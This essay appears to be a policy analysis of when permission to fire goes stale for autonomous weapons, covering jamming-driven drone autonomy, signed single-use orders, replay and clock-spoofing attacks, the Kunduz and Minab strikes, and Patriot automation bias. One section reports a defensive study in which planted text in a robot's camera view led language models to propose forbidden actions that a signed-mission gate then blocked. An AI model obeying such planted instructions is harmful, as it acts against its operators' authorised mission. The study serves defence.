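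Neither supporters nor critics seem to have seen the 2023 edition as a major loosening. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, found that it had not changed radically. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise describes the revisions as clarifications rather than substantial changes. The drafters may have considered the sentence redundant.

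The apparently overdue update that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered would be an easy place to restore the old sentence.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards drones that carry on when the link fails. Small attack drones are especially likely to lose the link near the end of a flight, when the pilot most needs its live video to steer. As the drone descends, trees and buildings come between its antenna and the pilot's, and jammers tend to sit close to the vehicles they protect.

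With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself through the last part of the attack. In a typical design, the pilot marks the target on his screen while the video link still works. Software stores that patch of the image, finds the closest match in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. Because the tracking starts before the link fails, the drone doesn't have to wait for a timeout. At 30 metres a second, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from the target flies for ten seconds without any human control.

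Tan describes two cases from 2025, one that the American rule seems to allow and one that it does not. In Operation Spiderweb that June, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. That looks permissible under the 2012 wording, provided each drone stayed within its selected group.

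Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can operate where radio control is impossible, and can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without a human choosing them. Ukrainian intelligence, an adversary's service, describes it as autonomous. That description concerns what the munition can do, and doesn't prove that any particular attack took place without an operator's choice.

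Such proof is hard to get, because a lost link doesn't show who chose the target. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. An operator could have picked each target before losing contact. The American Switchblade 600 was built for something similar. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after the data link failed, although operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

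It is also unclear how widely terminal guidance is used. Tan gives no counts or hit rates for it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, but that figure covers all drones, including those that pilots steer all the way to impact.

An invented example shows why the hit rate might rise sharply. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target 80 percent of the time, and jamming breaks the link on 75 percent of flights. If every drone that loses its link misses, only 20 percent of all drones hit. If onboard guidance hits 70 percent of the time after the link fails, about 73 percent of all drones hit, and the army needs about 1.4 drones for each hit instead of five. The same software would add almost nothing if there were no jamming.

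### Should a drone finish the attack alone?

Supporters of terminal guidance can point out that a human pilot has already seen the vehicle, chosen it and consented to the attack. A bullet can't be recalled either, and armies have long used missiles that home in on a target after launch without further orders.

They can also argue that the other outcomes aren't safe. A drone in its final dive may have no time to circle or return, so if it doesn't finish the attack, it will often crash at a place nobody chose. In the example above, 750 of every 1,000 drones lose their link, and without guidance all 750 come down away from the chosen target with an explosive charge. Guidance reduces that number to 225, because the other 525 hit the target.

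Critics can reply that what a failed drone hits matters as much as how often drones fail. A drone that falls out of control will often land in a field, but a tracking error may steer it into the object that most resembles the target, which is likely to be another vehicle with people inside. If that happened on one in 20 of the flights without a link, 1,000 launches would lead to about 38 attacks on something the pilot had not chosen. The pilot could not stop these attacks and might never find out about them, because the video ended before the impact.

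The facts can also change after he makes his choice. This can happen even when the link works, but losing the link makes the problem worse, especially if it fails early. If the link fails ten seconds before the strike, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can cover only about 83 metres, and a tracker that has locked on can follow it. If the link fails 20 minutes before, the tank can travel ten kilometres and could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres.

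Tan considers a case of the second kind, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the link is lost, no human can settle the question, so the drones must either abandon the attack or select tanks without human input. According to Tan, searching would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

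Jamming makes it tempting to let a drone search for vehicles to attack. If the drone can already recognise vehicles and finish an attack by itself, adding the search may require little more than new software. As enemy jammers reach further, the link fails earlier and the drone has to do more of the work alone. A drone that trails an optical fibre avoids this problem because radio jammers don't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed until impact. However, the cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break.

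The case for finishing the attack is strong when the drone is a few seconds from impact and has locked on to a target the pilot has just seen. It weakens with every second of flight after the link fails, and it doesn't extend to a drone that has lost sight of the target and starts looking for another. A designer can build that limit into the switch, so that if the drone loses track of the target while the link is down, the approval to attack lapses and the drone steers for empty ground if it still can.

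## When permission outlives the facts

A lost track is one sign that an approval is out of date, but an approval can also go out of date while the track is steady and the link works. When the man at the depot fence drops his rifle four seconds after the operator approves the shot, he is still in the centre of the camera's picture.

### What an authorisation depends on

An authorisation covers a particular target, place and time, and comes from somebody entitled to give it under the rules of engagement then in force. If any of these changes, the authorisation is stale, even if nobody has withdrawn it.

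| It depends on | At the depot | It goes stale when | Who or what can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A man with a rifle at the east fence | He drops the rifle | The operator; the robot, if its software recognises surrender |
| Place | Nobody else is near him | A farmer walks up | The cameras, if the farmer is in view |
| Time | The order covers the night | Dawn comes and a relief column is due | The robot's clock |
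| Issuer | The operator may approve shots | His commander relieves him | People at headquarters |
| Rules of engagement | Weapons tight | Headquarters orders weapons hold | People at headquarters |

The robot can detect the first three changes with a good enough camera or clock, but it can detect the last two only if it receives a message.

A stale authorisation was right when the operator gave it, but the facts have since changed. If the operator mistakes a returning guard for a raider, the approval is wrong from the start, and a time limit can only shorten the period in which it does harm.

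### Checking first and acting later

Programmers call the same problem in software a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error. Suppose an ordinary user asks a program with an administrator's rights to add a line to a file. The program confirms that the user may change that file, then opens it by name. In the millisecond between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password list, so the program adds the line to the password list without having checked whether the user may change it.

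One remedy is to open the file first and then check the open file. The depot robot does something similar when it confirms before firing that the track is still the same one. Programmers can also lock a file so that nobody changes it between the check and the use. A weapon has no equivalent lock, because its operator can't stop people near the target from moving while the round is in the air. Its designers can only repeat the check as late as possible and shorten the time between the last check and the impact.

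The facts behind an approval may be older than the approval limit suggests. If the depot's video arrives a second late, and the operator looks down at his orders for three seconds before he presses the button, a ten-second approval lets the robot fire on facts up to 14 seconds old. The limit should therefore run from when the camera took the picture the operator last saw.

### How long a permission stays safe

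Suppose an operator approves a strike after checking that nobody is within 100 metres of the target. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second can reach the target in 71 seconds, and a car travelling at 15 metres a second can reach it in under seven. If the warhead throws fragments 30 metres, the walker can enter the danger area in 50 seconds and the car in under five.

The earliest possible arrival at the target varies greatly from place to place:

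| Where the target is | Who could arrive first | Earliest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A street with a doorway 10 metres away | A pedestrian | 7 seconds |
| A clearing with 100 metres of open ground around it | A pedestrian | 71 seconds |
| A road that is empty for 100 metres | A car | Under 7 seconds |
| A desert that is empty for 2 kilometres | A pedestrian | 24 minutes |
| The same desert with a track across it | A car | A little over 2 minutes |

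The weapon matters too, because a larger warhead endangers people sooner and a slow drone uses up more of the available time. But the same drone with the same warhead could rely on one check for 24 minutes in the desert and seven seconds in the street. A manufacturer therefore can't set one safe expiry time for the weapon, so whoever approves the attack has to set it for the place.

After the earliest arrival time, the risk depends on how busy the place is. Suppose people reach the target in the clearing at random, once every ten minutes on average. If the weapon arrives five minutes after the check, the chance that someone has reached the target by then is about 32 percent. At night, when someone comes once every ten hours on average, the chance is about 0.6 percent.

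A cruise missile that flies for an hour is in the air longer than any of the times in the table. Planners who fire one at a building have to rely on facts that change more slowly, such as what the building is for and when it is usually empty.

### Expiry and revocation

An authorisation expires when its time limit runs out, but a person can revoke it sooner by sending a cancellation. Expiry works without a communications link, provided the clock is trustworthy. Revocation needs a link and somebody who has noticed that the facts have changed, but it can deal with changes that nobody foresaw when setting the time limit.

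If the facts change at a random moment during a 60-second approval, the stale approval lasts another 30 seconds on average and never more than 60. If an approval ends only when it is revoked, a stale one might last ten seconds over a good link, but under jamming it could last indefinitely. A robot that uses both methods stops when the approval expires or a revocation arrives, whichever comes first.

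Short time limits make more work for the operator. Keeping a 60-second approval in force throughout an eight-hour watch takes 480 renewals, and a ten-second approval takes 2,880. Each missed renewal disarms the robot. An operator who has to renew this often will probably stop studying the picture before each renewal and extend the permission without checking the facts again.

The clock needn't be very accurate. A cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts in a million gains or loses less than two seconds a day. The clock error of a third of a second that disabled Patriot at Dhahran would hardly matter to an approval that lasts a minute. The greater danger is an enemy who changes the time. If the robot takes its time from satellite signals, a false signal that sets the clock back an hour can make every approval that expired during that hour valid again. Timing approvals with an internal counter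 that only counts upwards, and that no radio signal can reset, prevents this.

But if the counter starts when the order arrives, an enemy could block an order at noon, record it and deliver it at one o'clock, and the robot would treat it as new. To prevent this, the robot can send a new random number with each request for approval and start the counter when it sends the request. It then accepts only a reply that contains the same number and arrives within the time limit. The operator needs a link to give permission this way, but the permission expires even if the link is lost.

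### Signed orders that work only once

Time limits don't help if an enemy can forge orders. A digital signature lets the robot check who wrote an order. The operator's console uses a secret key to compute a long number from the order's exact text. The robot has a matching public key, which can verify that number but can't produce one. If anyone alters a single character of the order, the check fails.

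The signature doesn't show whether the order is new. In a replay attack, an enemy can record tonight's order to fire and transmit it again tomorrow, when a friendly patrol is at the fence, and its signature will still be valid. He doesn't need to be able to read the order if he saw the gun fire after it was sent. To stop this, the console gives each order a number that it never uses again, and the robot keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted so that it can reject repeats.

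Expiry keeps that list short, because the robot refuses expired orders anyway and can delete their numbers. The robot should discard its approvals when it restarts, but the list has to survive a loss of power. Otherwise, an enemy who interrupts the power can replay an order that hasn't yet expired.

A complete order for the depot might read: "Robot 4 may fire one burst at track 17 in the east sector before 03:12:40, on the duty officer's authority, under version 3 of the rules, order number 8841." Any other robot would reject this order, and Robot 4 would reject it after 03:12:40. If headquarters issues version 4 of the rules, Robot 4 can reject orders signed under version 3 once it receives notice of the change. Until then, only the expiry time limits how long it can act on an outdated order.

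### AuthGuard-R

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) developed orders of this kind for civilian robots whose plans come from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. In their example, a hospital robot must take medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice to deliver to Station 103 instead. The notice might be genuine, malicious or out of date, and the language model may treat it as an instruction. A program that checks only for collisions and speeding will allow the detour, because the route to Station 103 is safe.

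Under AuthGuard-R, the operator confirms and signs a structured mission. It names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions that must hold, an expiry time and a single-use number. The language model can propose actions but can't change the mission. Before each action, a separate program called the authorisation gate goes through a fixed series of checks:

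1. The signature is valid.
2. The mission has not expired.
3. Nobody has revoked the mission, and the robot has not already completed it.
4. The mission is for this robot.
5. The action is within the mission's limits and all its conditions hold.
6. Everyone whose approval the action needs has given it.

A second gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both gates accept the action. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission version that replaces the old one. The authorisation gate also rejects an action if its information about the robot's state is out of date or if its own software reports an error.

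Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. They planted false instructions in camera text, audio transcripts and printed notes. Half the trials used prepared wording, and in the other half a second copy of the model rewrote the attack based on the first copy's response.

| Language model | Attack | Trials in which the model proposed a forbidden action | Forbidden actions the gate rejected |
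|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prepared wording | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a second model | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prepared wording | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a second model | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The gate rejected all 109 forbidden actions. In a separate test, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote the forbidden actions themselves, including a replayed order and an order meant for another robot. They report eleven attacks, though their breakdown by type adds to ten. The safety gate alone let every attack through, while the two gates together stopped them all and still allowed seven legitimate actions.

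If the 109 cases were independent random samples, the gate could still fail in up to about 2.7 percent of such cases (with 95 percent confidence). But the gate applies fixed rules, so its reliability depends mostly on whether the mission contains the right limits and conditions. One mission in an early run left out the condition that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted an improper return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

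There is less evidence on stale permission. The gate is designed to reject expired missions, and Chepuri and Srivastava prove that a completed, revoked or expired mission can't run again as long as the gate's records survive a crash. They tested a replay but don't list a separate test of a mission that had only expired. They also haven't yet run the system on a robot or in a full simulator, and none of their missions involves a weapon.

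On the depot robot, this kind of gate would reject last night's order and an order issued for a different gun. It would block the shot at the man who dropped his rifle only if the order included the condition "while he is holding a rifle" and the robot's sensors could detect that he no longer was.

### Limits on time and area

American policy already makes permission to fire expire in some circumstances. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from the operator.

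The requirement sets no specific limit in seconds or metres, which seems right because the safe period varies so much between a street and a desert. But someone then has to set those limits for each attack, or the weapon can't detect when it has exceeded them.

A weapon may stay within well-chosen limits on time and place and still arrive after a bus full of civilians has stopped beside the target. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could make "nobody within 100 metres" one of them. The weapon would then need a sensor that can check whether anyone is that close.

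There is a similar gap in Tan's example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation. After the tanks scatter, the drones may still be within the approved time and area. Tan says that if the swarm then attacks individual tanks and breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

The directive doesn't apply to mines, although a mine is an extreme case of permission that outlives the facts. Whoever lays a mine is in effect authorising an attack on anyone who steps on it, possibly decades later, and usually can't revoke that permission.

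Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may stay active. At least 90 percent of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10 percent of mines, the most allowed, and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail no more than 1 percent of the time.

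For anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, the treaty broadly requires either the same mechanisms or a marked, fenced area that military personnel monitor. An armed robot's permission to fire could likewise lapse unless somebody is supervising the robot.

The treaty's limits are useful to engineers because a test can show whether a mine meets them. But 30 days is far longer than anyone can expect a path to stay free of civilians, so these limits mainly reduce the danger after a battle has moved on. Most countries later decided that expiry was not enough and joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines.

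### Whether a hold order needs less proof

A forged order to fire can kill a friend, while a forged order to hold fire leaves the fence undefended. The threshold rule for uncertain targets also applies to uncertain orders. If wrongly firing is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the robot should obey an order to fire only if the order is more than 80 percent likely to be genuine. It should obey an order to hold fire if that order is more than 20 percent likely to be genuine, because ignoring a genuine one is four times as bad as obeying a forged one.

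This is a reason to accept a stop command even from people who could never authorise a shot. A guard without a key may see a child behind the target, or the operator's signature on a stop command may arrive damaged. Chepuri and Srivastava give the robot a separate standing permission for a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a human for help, so it can perform them without a valid mission.

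The objection is that an enemy will send false stops. Chepuri and Srivastava count this as an attack too, since someone who keeps a robot halted with false warnings has defeated it without causing an accident. How much the enemy gains depends on what the robot does when it loses contact. If it holds fire, an enemy with a jammer can disarm it anyway, though a single forged message is cheaper and harder to trace. If it is designed to fight on through jamming, a forged stop can keep it from firing when a jammer can't.

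As a reasonable compromise, the depot robot could hold fire for 30 seconds on an unsigned stop command and alert the operator, who would then extend the hold or end it. A signed stop would last until somebody gave fresh consent to fire. If unsigned stops kept arriving during a raid, the operator could set the robot to ignore them, but it would then also ignore an unsigned stop from a guard who had seen a child.

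### The hospital at Kunduz

People can also be slow to act on a stop request that doesn't come through the chain of command. On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Humans made every decision to fire, and the crew mistook the hospital for the building they were looking for, which Taliban fighters had reportedly seized.

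General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, gave a timeline that November:

- One minute before the attack, the crew told their headquarters they were about to fire and gave the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match.
- At 2:08 a.m. the gunship opened fire.
- At 2:20 the charity told an American officer by telephone that its hospital was under attack.
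- At 2:37 headquarters and the special operations commander realised the mistake. The gunship had already stopped firing.

The call was in effect a hold order, backed by weak proof, from someone with no authority over the aircraft. Under the 20 percent rule, the officer should have had the attack paused at once and checked the claim afterwards. Instead, headquarters took 17 minutes to work out what was happening, a delay that a better radio would not have removed.

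Expiry might have helped a little. If the crew's permission had lapsed every five minutes, they would have had to ask again at 2:13, 2:18 and 2:23, and the third request would have reached headquarters three minutes after the charity's call. Somebody might then have connected the request with the call. But expiry would not have prevented the first five minutes of firing, and headquarters, which had already missed the match once, might have renewed the permission.

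### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who said it found a series of preventable failures, including outdated intelligence. As of September 21, the Pentagon had not released its report and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

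The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* (2026), walls separated it from the compound by about 2017, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database.

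Humans made these decisions too. Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected it to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data, and Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. The planners were also under great pressure. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the units responsible for protecting civilians never reviewed the school, according to the Los Angeles Times.

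An expiry time on the strike order would probably not have saved the school, because the order could have been minutes old and still relied on a database entry that had been wrong for about nine years. The entry needed its own expiry date. A targeting system could store the date when somebody last confirmed each fact, and be blocked from proposing a site for attack if that date was too old. Information about how a building is used might expire after some months. If each new check took an analyst half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which commanders would have to allow for before a war began.

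Software could do part of that work. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope automated comparisons with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a human to review. Such comparisons would have had a good chance of helping at Minab, where the football field was visible from space. But a flag is useful only if it reaches the person choosing the target, and the analyst's 2019 note never reached that person.

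## The human decision as the switch

An analyst who spots an outdated target, an officer who recalls a robot and an operator who approves a shot are parts of the switch because each can move a weapon between firing and holding fire. Any of them can fail to act in time.

The case for giving people this job is that they have information the machine lacks. The depot robot's operator may know that a patrol is due back at four, that one of its members limps, and that the sentry at the gate has just seen its lamp go out. The robot's camera shows none of this. The operator can also telephone somebody and ask. If the robot shoots the wrong man, the operator can explain the decision and answer for it.

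To use what he knows, the operator needs time to think, information the software hasn't already used, the skill to interpret it, and a control that stops the gun. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. On the night the USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets, others in the carrier's group had the information to object, but no order to cease fire took effect in time. An operator whose screen shows only the word "missile" has a working stop button but no grounds for pressing it.

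### A time budget for an incoming missile

Time is the easiest of these needs to calculate. The table gives an invented but plausible time budget for a ship that defends itself with interceptor missiles.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar confirms that a moving object is real | 4 |
| Display | The track appears on the operator's screen | 1 |
| Understanding | The operator notices it and checks its speed, course and IFF | 10 |
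| Decision | He makes up his mind and presses a button | 5 |
| Launch | The launcher prepares and fires an interceptor | 5 |
| Flight | The interceptor reaches the missile | 5 |

The whole sequence takes 30 seconds. The ship also needs to destroy the missile at least three kilometres away, so that the wreckage doesn't hit it. Under control by consent, the radar must therefore pick up the missile at a range of at least

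3 km + 30 seconds × the missile's speed

which is 12 kilometres for a missile flying at 300 metres a second.

Under control by veto, the software launches at the last useful moment without waiting for the operator, who can keep deliberating while the interceptor flies. He reaches a decision 20 seconds after the radar first detects the missile, and a command to destroy the interceptor takes another second to arrive. The 30 seconds in the formula therefore become 21, and the minimum range falls to 9.3 kilometres. The software alone needs 14 seconds for detection, launch and flight, so it can still hit a missile that appears at 7.2 kilometres, but the interceptor then strikes before the operator has decided.

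| Missile's speed | Consent is possible | Only veto is left | The software can hit it, but nobody can veto in time | Too late to hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | Beyond 12 km | 9.3 to 12 km | 7.2 to 9.3 km | Under 7.2 km |
| 1,000 m/s | Beyond 33 km | 24 to 33 km | 17 to 24 km | Under 17 km |
| 2,000 m/s | Beyond 63 km | 45 to 63 km | 31 to 45 km | Under 31 km |

The curve of the Earth often determines which column applies. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying five metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile takes 83 seconds to come within three kilometres of the ship, which leaves 53 seconds to spare for consent. At 1,000 metres a second it takes 25 seconds, which is too short for consent but leaves four seconds to spare for a veto. The same crew with the same equipment can therefore approve each shot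 at the slower missile but not at the faster one.

Ten seconds for understanding may be optimistic. In Bertuccelli's student estimates for Patriot, verifying and identifying a target takes 10 to 60 seconds. Even a full minute would fit within the time available against the slower missile, but against the faster one, an operator who needed 15 seconds instead of ten would lose the veto as well.

The operator has extra time under veto only because somebody can destroy the interceptor in flight. Nobody can recall a shell, so the operator of a ship's gun has to veto before it fires, which is the same deadline he would have under consent. Switching the gun from consent to veto therefore changes only what it does if he doesn't decide in time.

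A raid of several missiles uses up the available decision time much faster. One operator who spends 15 seconds on each track finishes with the first missile after 20 seconds, the fourth after 65 and the fifth after 80. If all the missiles are the slower type and appear together at 28 kilometres, the last useful moment to consent is at 73 seconds, so he can approve four shots. The ship can add operators, or let one person approve firing on the whole raid with a single decision. A single decision is quicker, but the operator then also approves firing on any friendly aircraft flying among the missiles.

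When even a veto would be too slow, a human can decide only in advance, by choosing the automatic mode and setting the sector and hours in which it applies. This is still a human decision to kill, but the person makes it before seeing the target.

### What the Army found about its Patriot crews

A crew that has enough time to question the machine may still not do so. After Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the air-defence branch had reached that point. He worried about what he called a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation".

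Hawley and his colleagues spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on the question. They read the boards of inquiry's documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. Official investigators had already examined in detail what each operator did, so Hawley's team looked for causes that went back years.

Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion were fratricides (attacks on one's own side), a rate of 18 percent, which Vane considered unacceptable. Eleven engagements are too few to give a good estimate of how often Patriot crews would make such mistakes in another war. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 2 to 52 percent.

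Hawley traces the two shoot-downs to a chain of earlier decisions:

- Engineers automated what they could and left the operators to "take care of" the rest. During design and testing, hardly anyone worked out what the rest consisted of, or whether a person could do it.
- Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers didn't fully correct this, and the warning never reached the crews' training or procedures.
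- Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged the branch to trust the system without question.
- Instructors drilled routines, as they did for setting up the equipment, and examiners tested whether crews could repeat them. Crews who were good at the routines believed they were ready for combat.
- The Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, both in the batteries and at battalion headquarters.

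The result was automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its record justifies. People stop watching closely and do what the machine recommends. Hawley argues that the operators deserve only a small part of the blame.

His explanation fits the evidence, but that evidence is thin for a causal claim. He had two accidents to study, no comparison group of sceptical crews, and a client who had named vigilance and trust as the problem before the work began. Some of the supporting quotations come from classified reports that outsiders can't check. The test results are probably his strongest evidence, since the Army had a record of the software's mistakes before the war and failed to pass it on.

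The laboratory made two main recommendations in October 2004. The first was that the Army redesign the automation, the operators' role and the command arrangements so that soldiers, not the software, make the final decision to fire. The second was that it reconsider how much expertise crews need to operate such a lethal weapon. A month later the Defense Science Board backed both recommendations and asked for training that includes confusing scenarios and surprises. Army trainers then commissioned two longer reports, one on designing for human supervision and one on training for it, and the laboratory's staff joined the tests of new Patriot software.

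Unannounced surprises matter because a real crew rarely gets to practise doubting the software. Software that labels one friendly sortie in 10,000 "hostile" would have produced about 13 "hostile" labels, true and false, in the 30 days of the Iraq campaign. That is one every 55 hours across the whole theatre, and any single crew would have seen far fewer. An operator could finish the war without seeing a false label, and the first one he saw might be on a friendly aircraft returning to base.

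### When a human check makes things worse

Consent is worth having only if the operator stops more wrong shots than right ones, after allowing for how bad each error is. Take an operator who rejects 80 percent of false "hostile" labels, but also rejects 5 percent of correct ones, and count a wrongful shot as four times as bad as a wrongful hold. If *f* is the share of "hostile" labels that are false, then for each label:

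- Harm the operator prevents: 4 × 0.8 × *f*
- Harm he causes: 0.05 × (1 − *f*)

The two are equal when *f* is about 1.5 percent. The operator helps if the software is wrong more often than that, but if it is wrong less often, he does more harm than good, even though he is careful and usually right.

With the illustrative error rate for Iraq in 2003, 4.1 of 13.1 "hostile" labels were false (31 percent). This operator would prevent about three wrongful shots and let through an average of half a missile. In the raid with 30 missiles and 100 friendly sorties, where the software produces only 0.01 false labels, he would prevent almost no wrongful shots and let through an average of 1.5 missiles. So a commander who requires consent in both situations is making a mistake in one of them, as is a commander who never requires it.

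Automation bias weakens the human check without changing the procedure. An operator who has learned to trust the software might reject only 10 percent of its false labels. Over Iraq, that operator would approve 3.7 of the 4.1 mistaken shots, and anyone inspecting the records would still see a weapon under control by consent.

Armies could measure this by planting false tracks in a simulator and counting how many a crew rejects. About 20 false tracks are usually enough to tell a crew that catches 80 percent from one that catches half. Trainers should also include tracks that represent real missiles, because a crew can score perfectly on false tracks by rejecting everything. Crews will probably do better in the simulator than in combat, since they expect tricks there and aren't afraid of dying.

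### Responsibility and the person who only ratifies

People who want a human to approve each attack often hold that a person should make any decision to kill and be answerable for it, and that a machine cannot be praised or punished. On this view, a human decision has value even when the human is no more accurate than the software.

An operator's approval can become a formality. If he has five seconds and sees only what the software has selected for him, he takes the blame for a decision he had little chance to influence. The Army board that recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case arguably blamed him in this way, since he had only seconds to react. Responsibility can also rest with the commander who chose the mode, or with officials who fielded software they knew to be unreliable, all of whom had months to decide.

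CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when and what to strike. Bondar and Mande, who wrote it, expect such software to do this soon without an operator in the loop. They want the Pentagon to count a program as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it runs on a server far from any munition. An advantage of their proposal is that it applies to the system that actually makes the decision. It would not cover a program that only recommends targets to a person who always agrees, because the person still formally selects them.

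Bondar and Mande don't argue for slowing down, though. They say a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and Bondar and Mande see software as the only way to run so many. Their staffing figures support automating navigation and coordination more strongly than automating the commander's decision, since the commander is only one of those three to six people.

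### From human control to human command

Critics of autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it. They argue that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who manages its every step. They think the human should become a commander as robots become more capable.

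Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army that NATO has adopted as its philosophy of command. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result he wants, the limits his subordinates must respect and how much risk they may take. The subordinates then decide how to achieve that result. The commander must still monitor progress and reassess the situation.

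Under control, the depot robot's operator approves each track. Under command, an officer might order the robot to keep armed intruders out until dawn, never to fire towards the road, and to accept its own destruction rather than risk hitting a guard. The robot would choose its own targets within those limits. The human switches the weapon to a fire-enabled state once, at dusk, for a class of targets.

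The time budget gives this proposal some support. When a raid is too fast or too large for a person to approve each engagement, the only meaningful thing they can still do is set limits beforehand. Commanders already do this when they put a battery in automatic mode. If only the button press counted as the human decision, those limits would be unimportant.

But mission command depends on mutual trust, and on subordinates who understand the reason for an order. A sergeant who receives the order about intruders knows without being told that it doesn't cover a lost child with a toy gun. If he is unsure, he asks, and if he fires recklessly, a court can try him. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. An officer commanding a robot therefore has to write down every exception that a sergeant would have supplied,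 and an order given at dusk could be out of date by morning.

"Meaningful" is also no easier to define when applied to "command" than to "control". Both phrases would be more useful if they included numbers, such as the shortest time a person has to intervene and the share of planted errors that crews catch.

### American policy in 2026

The United States does not explicitly require human control or command. The Defense Department's directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but it does not require a human in the loop. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

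A flexible standard suits weapons that leave very different amounts of time for a human decision. Requiring individual consent would leave the ship in the example defenceless against the faster missile, while letting every weapon fire unless a human vetoes it would be too lax for a gun on a fence. But "appropriate" gives a tester nothing to measure. Outsiders can't learn its meaning from past decisions either, because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has begun to ask for more information, and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains a section on notification when the department waives the directive's requirements. The AGORA database of AI rules lists it as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section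 1061*.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine envisions AI that acts under human monitoring, but it also says the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

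The argument from speed is sound for missile defence, where there are only seconds to respond because the enemy has already fired. It is much weaker for attacks that an army plans itself. The planners who chose the school at Minab were under pressure from the number of targets their own side wanted to strike in a day, not from an imminent attack.

The Pentagon says a human stays in the loop for critical decisions. That assurance describes current practice, which the department could change under its own directive if senior officials approved or an exemption applied.

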